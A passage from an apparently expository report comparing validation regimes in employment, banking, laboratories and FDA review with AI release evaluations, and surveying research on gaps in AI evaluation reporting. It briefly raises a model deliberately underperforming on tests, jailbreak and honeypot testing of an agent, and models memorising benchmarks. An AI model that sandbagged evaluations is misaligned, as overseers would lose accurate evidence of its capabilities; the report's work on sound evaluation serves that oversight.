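| Purpose to declare | The job and the decision, such as hiring or promotion | The model's intended use in the bank | The test method and the materials it covers | The question, and the model's part in answering it |
| Evidence | A validity report, ready for inspectors | Validation records, ready for examiners | Validation records and a statement of fitness for use | A plan and a report for the regulator |
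| Groups covered | Race, sex and ethnic group | No demographic groups, but a range of inputs and market conditions | No groups of people, but types of sample and a measuring range | The patients affected by the model |
| After a failure | Change the test, justify it or drop it | Restrict the model or stop using it | Stop work and recheck past results | Add evidence or controls, or change the model or its role |
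| Who can refuse | Agencies and courts, usually after use begins | The bank's own reviewers, then its supervisors | The accreditation body | The FDA, before approval |
| Position in 2026 | Partly withdrawn, with more to follow | Replaced in April | 2017 edition | Draft of 2025, plus joint principles with the European regulator |

The US government weakened the first two regimes in 2026, so they are better guides to method than to current American policy.

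### Employment tests and the four-fifths comparison

Three American professional associations publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which tie validity to a particular interpretation and use of test scores. Under the 2014 edition, a school or employer that uses scores in a way the test's developer has not validated must itself justify that use. The associations have no inspectors, so the standards matter most where courts and agencies adopt them.

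Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gave similar principles legal weight in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the guidelines, an employer must validate a test that has an adverse impact, meaning that it selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than another. The agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as substantially lower.

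In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The ratio of the two rates is 50%, below the 80% threshold, so the employer normally has to show that its selection process is valid. If it had hired 20 of the Black applicants, the ratio would have been 83% and the agencies would usually have asked for nothing more.

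The comparison can miss a real difference. Suppose rejecting everyone with an arrest record excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 94%, which looks harmless. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and in a large sample the agencies would count that as adverse impact. The comparison can also raise a false alarm when few people are involved. If an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the ratio is 67%, but replacing one of the hired men with a woman would make the women's hiring rate twice the men's. The agencies would want more data before asking for validation.

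A similar comparison of AI systems would usually miss real differences, because a system fit for release passes almost every time. If an assistant answers 99% of English questions safely and 96% of Spanish ones, the ratio of the two rates is 97%, yet Spanish speakers receive unsafe answers four times as often. Evaluators should compare failure rates instead.

An employer whose test has an adverse impact needs a validity report. The agencies label certain items "essential", and a report missing any of them is incomplete unless the employer shows that the information was unobtainable or irrelevant. The essential items include the purpose of the test, the reasoning behind the pass mark, the make-up of the sample, and the relationship between scores and job performance in each group large enough to measure. An employer that adjusts its statistics must also report the unadjusted figures.

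The EEOC also says that a test's reputation, name, promotional literature, testimonials, and figures on how many others use it can never replace evidence of validity. An employer may use a validity study from elsewhere only if the people in both jobs do substantially the same main tasks and no other difference is likely to affect validity. Evidence that justifies a pass mark may also be too weak to justify ranking applicants by score. Each of these rules would exclude a familiar practice in AI, such as citing a benchmark's popularity as evidence of its validity, or relying on a study of a chatbot to justify releasing an agent that can run commands.

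Under the rules, an employer may keep using a test that lacks full support if it already has substantial evidence of the test's validity and is running a study to supply the rest. If that study doesn't show validity, the employer cannot use the interim permission as a defence.

The regime's weakness is that it targets discrimination rather than bad tests. A worthless test needs no validation if it rejects every group at the same rate. Nobody approves tests in advance either, so an employer may use a bad one for years before an agency or a rejected applicant challenges it.

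Federal agencies are now withdrawing the Guidelines. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions to the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the Office also found that the validation requirements "radically deviate" from what the statute requires. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that two other bodies have removed their versions, and that on 16 October the EEOC sent the White House, for review, a rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its own version. The EEOC's version stands until such a rule takes effect. Title VII still requires an employer to show that a test with a disparate impact is job-related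 and necessary for the business.

The dispute is largely about the burden of proof. Under the Guidelines, the employer has to show that the test is valid. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that common methods such as aptitude tests are job-related, and the challenger would have to prove that the test caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. If a release gate followed the Office's approach, the developer's evaluation would be presumed sound, and outsiders would have to find the flaw with much less access to the system.

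### Banks and effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The regulators expected banks to check whether a model's theory and data were sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened.

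The guidance also introduced "effective challenge", meaning that objective and knowledgeable people examine a model critically, find its limits and get it changed. This depends on reviewers having the competence to understand the model, enough influence that managers can't ignore their objections, and an incentive to find problems, which they lack if their bonuses depend on the launch. Developers could do some of the testing, but people with no stake in the outcome had to review it. If they found serious defects, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until it had fixed them. Banks were also responsible for validating models they bought from suppliers.

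Many institutions employ reviewers, but a requirement that reviewers have influence is less common. This requirement lets an examiner ask which models the reviewers have changed or blocked. If they have changed or blocked none in five years, the models may have been excellent, or the review may have been a formality.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and governance, but it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although the regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks use them. An AI developer can therefore borrow the method of effective challenge from banking, but has no settled American rule for applying it to language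 models.

### Laboratories and accreditation

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories that test things such as drinking water, steel and toys. An accreditation body inspects a laboratory and lists the methods the laboratory is competent to use. Accreditation for measuring lead in water does not show that a laboratory can measure lead in paint.

Before a laboratory relies on a method it has invented or modified, it must validate the method as thoroughly as the intended use requires. It records the requirements, the procedure and the results, and states whether the method is fit for that use. It also checks its results against those of other laboratories, often by testing samples that an organiser sends to all of them.

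The standard also covers borderline results. Suppose the limit for lead is 10 micrograms per litre and a laboratory measures 9.6, give or take 0.8. The sample passes if the laboratory compares only the measured value with the limit, but fails if the laboratory requires the whole range to be below the limit. A laboratory that reports a pass or a fail must document which rule it used and consider the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a sample. A safety evaluator could adopt this requirement immediately by adding one sentence to the protocol.

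When a laboratory discovers that its work was faulty, it has to assess the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, stop work, tell customers and recall reports. But accreditation covers only the laboratory's competence, not the decisions others base on its results.

### Drugs, devices and context of use

Unlike the other regimes, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new drug off the market until it is satisfied with the evidence. In January 2025 it published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce some of that evidence. One example in the guidance is a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, and the company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home.

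The company first states the question, which is which participants can safely go home. It then defines the *context of use*, the model's exact role and scope in answering that question. Next it assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Here both are high, because the model alone would decide and a participant sent home by mistake could die. The company then writes a plan for testing the model, ideally discusses it with the FDA, carries it out, and reports the results and any departures from the plan. Finally, it decides whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

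If a model fails its assessment, the company can collect more evidence, add controls, rebuild the model or reduce its role. For example, the model could advise a doctor who also has a blood test result to consider. This can make the same model safer to use, provided the company then shows that the doctor catches its mistakes.

Agents, which plan and act through software tools, are harder to fit into this scheme. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, reviewed 113 sources and interviewed 18 experts about agents in drug development. They found that existing guidance covers intended use, data and monitoring fairly well, but does not specify minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy, controlling its tools or reconstructing what it did. In one of their examples, an agent ranks hospitals for a clinical trial. One component reads the trial's requirements correctly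 and another correctly retrieves past enrolment, but the ranking is misleading because a faulty hand-off leaves out the hospitals' current capacity.

*VITAL* calls for a fuller context of use that also lists permitted data, prohibited actions, the points at which a human takes over, and the decisions that the output will influence. The assessor rates the agent's risk by what it could reach through its tools and credentials if controls failed, as well as by its intended task. Human review does not lower that initial rating, because it is a control and needs testing like any other. The Hugging Face break-in showed that this approach would suit frontier models. But most of the *VITAL* team work for companies that develop drugs or sell AI and trial services, and the team acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would reach the same conclusions using the framework.

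### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, developed a model that repeatedly scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis. It used data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although the FDA had not reviewed it.

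Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent test of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The researchers reviewed 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and identified sepsis from clinical criteria and diagnosis codes. Counting only the scores that the model produced before sepsis began, they found an AUC of 0.63.

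Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the alarm set at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, of which about 843 involved sepsis. Seven out of eight alerts would have been false, and the model would have missed 1,709 cases, or 67%. The cases it caught included 183 in which clinicians had not given antibiotics promptly, and an alert was most likely to help those patients.

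Much of the gap between the two AUCs seems to come from timing. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors may already have ordered antibiotics, and the model used such orders as an input. It could therefore score well by detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis, which would not help warn them. The Uniform Guidelines address a related problem in employment testing by telling employers to keep test scores from influencing the performance ratings used to check the test. Otherwise, the ratings could agree with the scores even if the test did not predict performance.

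Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning that hospitals do before they turn the model on. The objection is fair for the choice of alarm threshold, but changing the threshold does not change the AUC. The study covered only one health system, and because it used past records, it could not show how alerts would have changed treatment. The health news site STAT reported that in 2022 Epic released a revised version with a different definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also using Michigan records, found that the earlier version did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis.

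If Epic had been required to define a context of use before any hospital switched the model on, it would have had to state whether the model was for recognising sepsis or for warning doctors who did not yet suspect it. Evidence for a warning model has to come from before the doctors act.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose assistant, so a developer cannot write a single context of use for the whole product. It can write one for each danger its release gate covers. For example, it might claim that a particular version, offered only through monitored accounts, does not enable untrained people to carry out a certain kind of attack. A pass would not cover dangers the developer had not listed, so this is a weaker assurance than the FDA gets for a drug with a few approved uses. Companies that build narrower products on the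 same model can get stronger assurance because they know who their users are, but, as with the sepsis model, they would need to test it on their own users rather than rely on the developer's figures.

Effective challenge is the easiest requirement to apply to AI release evaluations, because it doesn't depend on a fixed use or a record of past harms. It requires that reviewers be able to see the evidence and delay the release.

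AI evaluators can check predictions against outcomes for common harms, but not for rare catastrophes. Wong and colleagues had 2,552 cases of sepsis. If a harm occurred once in every million conversations, collecting as many cases would take about 2.6 billion conversations, and no one should wait for those cases if each could kill thousands of people.

Employment testing offers a partial substitute. An employer can validate a test by showing that it is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. The EEOC expects the employer to compare the test's setting and complexity with those of the job. Some hacking evaluations come close to this standard because the model attacks real software. Multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods fall short because they measure a construct, for which the agencies generally wanted a study linking the test to actual performance.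 Few tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons could meet that requirement, since the actual performance would be a crime. Evaluators can instead run supervised laboratory trials with harmless organisms, but these are slow and still differ from the dangerous task.

AI release decisions have to treat small samples in the opposite way from hiring rules. When an employer has hired only a few people, the agencies do not assume adverse impact, and the employer keeps collecting data. That is reasonable in hiring, because a mistaken accusation does harm and more applicants will arrive. If testers have tried only a few attacks on a model that could cause a catastrophe, the missing evidence should be a reason to delay release. Similarly, allowing a test to be used while a study continues makes sense for harms that a company can undo, such as when it can withdraw a model that runs on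 its own servers. A company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

AI evaluators can already meet some requirements of laboratory accreditation, such as documenting their methods and decision rules and warning customers when they find a mistake in old results. Comparing results between laboratories is less informative for AI models than for water samples, because the organiser can put a known amount of lead in the water but usually doesn't know what a model can really do. If a model deliberately underperforms, every laboratory may get the same wrong answer.

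Frequent new versions are a problem for all four regimes, and the FDA has the most developed answer. A company that makes an AI medical device can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what results are required. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change needs one. A developer of a general-purpose model could treat a stricter abuse filter as a planned change, with a fixed set of tests to repeat. A newly trained model should usually count as a new product, because it may have abilities that the old tests were not designed to find.

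## What evaluation reports document, and what experts say they should

When a company releases a general-purpose AI model, it usually publishes a model report or system card describing its safety tests. Unlike a drug company applying to the FDA, it largely decides what to include. Researchers have compared these reports, and the benchmarks behind them, with lists of what a careful reader would need. Much of the information they found missing is needed for a release decision.

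### How benchmark designers define and sample what they test

Developers take many of their test questions from published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 papers to decide which ones introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

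For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon its designers wanted to measure, the task they set, how they scored it, and the claims they made from the scores. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve primary-school math word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one.

About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten measured something with a stated and widely accepted definition. Safety benchmarks often have this problem because they test for contested properties such as "harmlessness". If one laboratory counts a needlessly frightening answer as harmful and another doesn't, the same model could pass one test and fail the other.

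Sampling was also weak. In 12% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from data that was easily available, and in another 27% some did. Only 17% used random sampling for any part of the test. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions reused from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger ones. A jailbreak test built from prompts on a public website would have a similar flaw, because it would include only published attacks, which the developer has probably already seen.

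Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. To calculate an upper bound, as for the medical assistant, a reader needs to know how many questions there were and how similar they were to each other.

These were research benchmarks from 2018 to 2024. About 8% concerned alignment, and most of their designers were not making release decisions. But a developer that uses one of them to decide on a release has to supply whatever the designers left out. The percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

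### What reports on released models leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside evaluators published between October 2023 and February 2025. Each report was scored on nine kinds of information, with 0 for absent, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for thorough coverage. The average score was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on their limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They did badly on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35), and worst on how the evaluators were selected and paid (0.15).

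Only 7 of the 20 reports gave any details of the testers' access and resources. This is a serious omission in a report on dangerous capabilities, because a low score means little if the testers had two days and could use only the public version of the model. Experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said the time needed for testing often conflicts with commercial pressure to launch. None of the reports specified what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training or a new set of tools.

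The gap between advice and practice is widest for assumptions. Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers on how to evaluate AI, and 23 recommended reporting the assumptions behind an evaluation. Twelve of the 20 reports mentioned their assumptions, but none covered them thoroughly. Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers to publish and justify their assumptions.

This scale measures whether readers have enough information to judge the evaluation for themselves, so a high score doesn't mean that the evaluation was good. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed the evaluation, for example, would get full marks for its information on review.

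Reports on chemical and biological dangers have a more detailed standard. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues consulted experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist of 28 criteria in six categories. The criteria include reporting which version of the model the testers used, how they brought out its abilities, how they checked the judge, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

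In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. On their best-documented tests, the reports at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. Two people scored most of the tests independently, and the companies could object before the scores were final. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had also helped to write STREAM.

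Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, so the developers could improve a lot by copying each other. No report met the other seven. None of them gave full details of elicitation or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. A developer that hasn't specified such evidence can explain away any score that turns out higher than expected.

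Two of the cases that Reed and colleagues describe show how an omission can mislead a decision-maker. The Gemini report compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini came out ahead on three tests and plausibly level with the experts on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had answered a harder version of the questions.)

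The other case concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have had a ceiling that neither model could get past. A release gate based only on whether the new model outscored the last one on the easier version would have missed the increase.

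### Scores that nobody else can reproduce

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automatically collects evaluation results from public sources. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

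Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the tool checks for. Because the collection is automatic, some of the missing details may exist in documents that the tool didn't process, but a reader would still have to find them before a launch.

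Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of those differences. But if a release depends on a score from a single source, nobody will notice such a difference, because there is no other score to compare it with.

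Developers may have better records than they publish. According to Reed and colleagues, several share many details of their tests with government institutes, and some of the information would be dangerous to publish. Under STREAM, an omission is acceptable if the developer cites security and an outside party confirms that the information exists. Security is a good reason to withhold a list of questions about making a pathogen, but a weak reason to withhold the number of questions.

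### What experts agree on

Most of the people who find these gaps are researchers with their own ideas about how to fill them. Evals-Consensus, which began inviting participants in early 2026, used the Delphi method to find out which practices a wider group would support. In this method, participants answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds let people change their minds after reading the arguments.

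According to a social media post, 121 participants in four groups considered 32 candidate practices and reached consensus on 27. They disagreed about pre-run checks that outsiders can verify, held-out data and piloting. The newsletter *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the project then published guidance on how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, along with a public statement signed by individuals and organisations around the world.

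The disagreements matter because all of these practices limit what a developer can do after seeing the results. An outsider can verify a check before a run if, for example, the developer deposits its threshold with somebody else, but that means showing unfinished plans to outsiders. Held-out data are questions that the developer keeps out of training or never sees. They protect against a model that has memorised the test, but secret questions are harder for other scientists to criticise.

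Piloting means trying out a small part of the test first. A pilot can reveal broken tools and ambiguous questions before they spoil the real result. But it also shows roughly how the model will do, so a developer that sets its threshold after the pilot already knows part of the result. The obvious compromise is to set the threshold before the pilot and leave the pilot questions out of the final score.

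How much weight the consensus deserves depends partly on who took part. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the study as following a preregistered protocol, which makes it harder for the organisers to redefine consensus after the vote. But the newsletter also invited readers to volunteer, and people who volunteer for a project on evaluation standards probably favour standards more than the average engineer working to a release deadline. Reviewers for The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, raised similar concerns about a 2023 survey that found broad agreement among experts on what AI laboratories should do. They worried that the sample might be biased and that people who support a practice in the abstract might not implement it.

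Some of the same people also worked on several of these proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* introduces David Manheim, who also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, as head of methodology at the consensus project. Anka Reuel worked on both *Evaluation Cards* and *Audit Cards*. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence for a recommendation than it would be if they had no contributors in common.

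### What the official guidance covers

Governments have also begun to write guidance. In January 2026, NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, in which a program or a language model scores the answers. Such guidance can help a developer run a set of questions properly, but it is less useful for trials in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with a model's help, or for tests in which experts spend weeks attacking a model's safeguards.

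NIST's draft influenced the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). Members met in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) wrote that their preliminary consensus reflected much of NIST's work, including the draft. The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026.

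*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises guidance for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses. Like NIST's draft, the guidance covers tests that score each answer without direct human judgement.

The network's document (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes three kinds of testing: attacks on safeguards, even automated ones; assessments that depend on experts in a particular field; and evaluations of agents. It notes that many of its practices still apply to agents, and refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents for the additional difficulties, such as designing the sandbox in which an agent runs.

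Those exclusions would cover most of the evidence behind OpenAI's decision on Astra. The jailbreak tests attacked safeguards, the honeypots tested an agent, and experts led the assessments that put Astra over the Critical threshold. The network reasonably started with the simplest case, because its members can agree on how to run a set of questions. But a developer could follow the guidance completely and still have no agreed method for the most important tests.

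Another gap is between a model and the system users get, which combines the model with instructions, tools and filters. Any of these additions can change how safe the model is. UK AISI reports that members of the network agree evaluators should test whole systems but have not settled how.

STREAM is more specific about evidence than either document because it asks developers to report the threat a test addresses and the results that would change the conclusion. Its first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers, not trials with human participants or red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. Because STREAM concerns only reporting, a developer could meet every criterion by accurately describing a poor test.

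PREP-Eval instead covers the process, with a step-by-step protocol for planning an evaluation, registering the plan in advance and reporting what happened. It is meant to correct common faults, including vague goals, unsystematic methods, thin records of the process and too much emphasis on tests before release. Testers must disclose any changes they make to their goals as a result of the analysis. Preregistration can show that a developer chose its threshold before seeing the score, but the threshold may still be far too lenient.

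*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), calls for the most openness. It recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough information for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. Someone must still decide whether a test with known limits is good enough for a release.

### A minimum validation file

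Together, these documents contain most of what a reviewer would need to judge an evaluation before a release. The table below combines them into one file and fills it in for the hypothetical medical assistant. It marks an item "Agreed" if STREAM includes it, because experts from several sectors advised on that standard. Their agreement is about chemical and biological benchmarks, and applying it to other dangers is itself a proposal. The totals from the Delphi study don't show how participants voted on each item.

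| Item | Example for the medical assistant | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and claim | Public release, if fewer than 1.5% of medication answers are unsafe, with at most a 5% chance of a false pass | Partly agreed: the claim, but not the decision |
| Risk scenario | A patient asks about combining two drugs and follows a dangerous answer | Agreed |
| System version | The exact model, instructions, tools and filters that patients will use | Agreed for the model and safeguards |
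| Test items | 1,000 questions, how the testers chose them, and one sample question with its answer | Agreed, except for the sampling method; held-out questions disputed |
| Elicitation | Prompts, settings, number of attempts and length of conversation | Agreed |
| Judge accuracy | 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, measured on answers that doctors checked | Partly agreed: a comparison with other judges, but not these measures |
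| Uncertainty | The 95% upper bound, adjusted for similar questions | Agreed, except for the adjustment |
| Subgroup results | Separate results for patients over 65 and for people taking several medicines | Proposal |
| Known faults | Few questions mention herbal remedies | Proposal |
| Remediation | A corrected fault and the new test that showed the correction worked | Proposal |
| Sign-off | Who accepted the evidence, and who objected | Proposal |
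| Expiry | A new model, new instructions or twelve months, whichever comes first | Proposal |

The agreed items mostly describe how testers produced a score, while most of the proposals concern how people use the score and how long they may rely on it. This is because scientists wrote the standards and need the first kind of information to repeat each other's work, but someone who has to approve a release needs both kinds.

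The purpose comes first because it determines how much detail the other items need. The entry should also include the threshold and the date the company set it. STREAM comes close to this by asking which results would rule a capability in or out, and whether the developer registered in advance the conditions that would disprove its conclusions.

The elicitation entry for the medical assistant would describe how the testers imitated patients. For a dangerous capability, it would also have to cover any extra training, tools and computing time. None of the three reports Reed and colleagues examined contained all of this.

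The entry on the judge should give its error rates, because readers can't correct a score using only a general assurance that someone compared the judge with humans.

Subgroup results have weaker support in the AI standards than in employment law, where regulators have expected them since 1978. Experts convened by the Center for Global Development, a research institute, discussed how evaluations of AI for development programmes should address issues such as safety and gender. They agreed that defining a minimum amount of data collection and analysis would be useful, since many governments and aid organisations can't afford the most advanced methods. A small organisation could meet a minimum requirement on subgroups by naming the groups it had not tested and excluding them from its claim.

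An evaluation report should list known faults, even those the testers think are harmless, so that a reviewer can decide whether they affect the particular release. The sparse coverage of herbal remedies, for example, might matter much more in some countries than in others. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers list the aspects of a phenomenon that a benchmark excludes and analyse the weaknesses of any older dataset they reuse.

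The sign-off should name a person who has the authority to refuse release, along with any reviewer who disagreed. STREAM recommends that developers report notable disagreements about what the results mean, and how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. If a company launched the day after the results arrived, this record would show that reviewers had little time to interpret them.

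None of the 20 reports in *Audit Cards* had an expiry condition. The most useful conditions are events, such as further training, a new tool or a new group of users. A date is a useful fallback for changes outside the company, such as attackers discovering a technique the testers did not know about.

### Is it too early for a standard?

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued in 2024 that evaluation was still more an art than a science. It cited a study in which small changes to prompt format shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If a regulator prescribes a way to prompt models before researchers know which way is right, every evaluator could make the same mistake.

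The virology test illustrates that danger. If a regulator had adopted the single-answer format in early 2025, developers would have kept using a version on which o3 and o1 looked equally capable, and could not have switched to SecureBio's better version until the regulator changed the rule. Participants at a Wilton Park meeting on AI in evidence synthesis (combining the results of many studies) similarly worried that standards might discourage innovation and go out of date quickly, and thought that broad guidelines would be easier to adapt.

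But this is mainly an argument against prescribing methods. A rule that developers must disclose the format of their questions would have allowed OpenAI to use either version of the virology test and helped readers interpret the result. Sensitivity to formatting makes disclosure more important, because a score that can change by 76 points means very little to someone who doesn't know the format. Most of the validation file consists of such disclosures. For example, testers must report how accurate their judge is, but they can choose which judge to use.

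Standards can also change. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes its first version as a starting point that is expected to be updated. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed an EU taskforce that would promote good evaluation practice and adapt it as the risks change. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are already asked for some of this information. Waiting also has drawbacks, since developers will go on releasing models in the meantime. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that governments and researchers must close the gap promptly.

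The objection about paperwork is harder to answer. A developer could fill in all twelve items vaguely, and an overworked reviewer might approve the file because every item had an answer. Reuel and colleagues observe that few people have used the many documentation forms researchers have proposed, partly because each form makes evaluators repeat the same information. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time that evaluators lack, particularly in small organisations, and that readers may struggle to verify a report's claims.

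Reuel and colleagues avoid some of this burden by filling in their cards automatically from existing records where possible and by accepting partial entries. That makes sense for a public database, where some information is better than none. A release gate needs a stricter rule, because a developer allowed to omit the judge's error rate has a reason to do so whenever the rate is high. Developers could still reuse text from a system card in the file, but a missing item would be a reason to delay or restrict the release.

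Most of the entries should take little extra work to report, since testers already have to choose a model version, a set of questions and a prompt to run an evaluation. The accuracy of the judge, the subgroup results and proper elicitation take more work because they require additional testing, which more careful writing can't replace.

A reviewer can check an evaluation report by giving it to a second team with access to the same system and asking them to repeat part of the test. If they can't work out what to do, the report is incomplete. If they follow it and get a very different score, the evaluation may be unreliable, or the report may be wrong. The reviewer would learn more from either result than from a completed checklist. The check would not show whether the test measured the right thing, because two teams can run the same flawed test and get the same score.

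## Experiments on whether safety tests measure what they claim

Researchers look for flaws that repeating a test would not reveal by keeping the model fixed, changing one feature of the test and seeing whether the score changes. If it changes a lot, the score depends on that feature as well as on the model. Many of the best experiments use puzzle games, programming tasks or customer service tasks, so they are better evidence of how safety tests could mislead than of how often they do.

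### Test software and computing time

A language model can't play a game or attack a network by itself. It needs a harness, a program that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls how much of the session it can remember. If the harness leaves out something the model would have in normal use, the test can miss abilities the model has.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day OpenAI released the model. The Standard harness treats every developer's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. Astra's best score was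 62.7% under Standard and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 percentage points. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none", but someone who saw only the Standard results would conclude that it needs a lot of reasoning to play well.

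OpenAI had already found a likely cause in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra also support this explanation.

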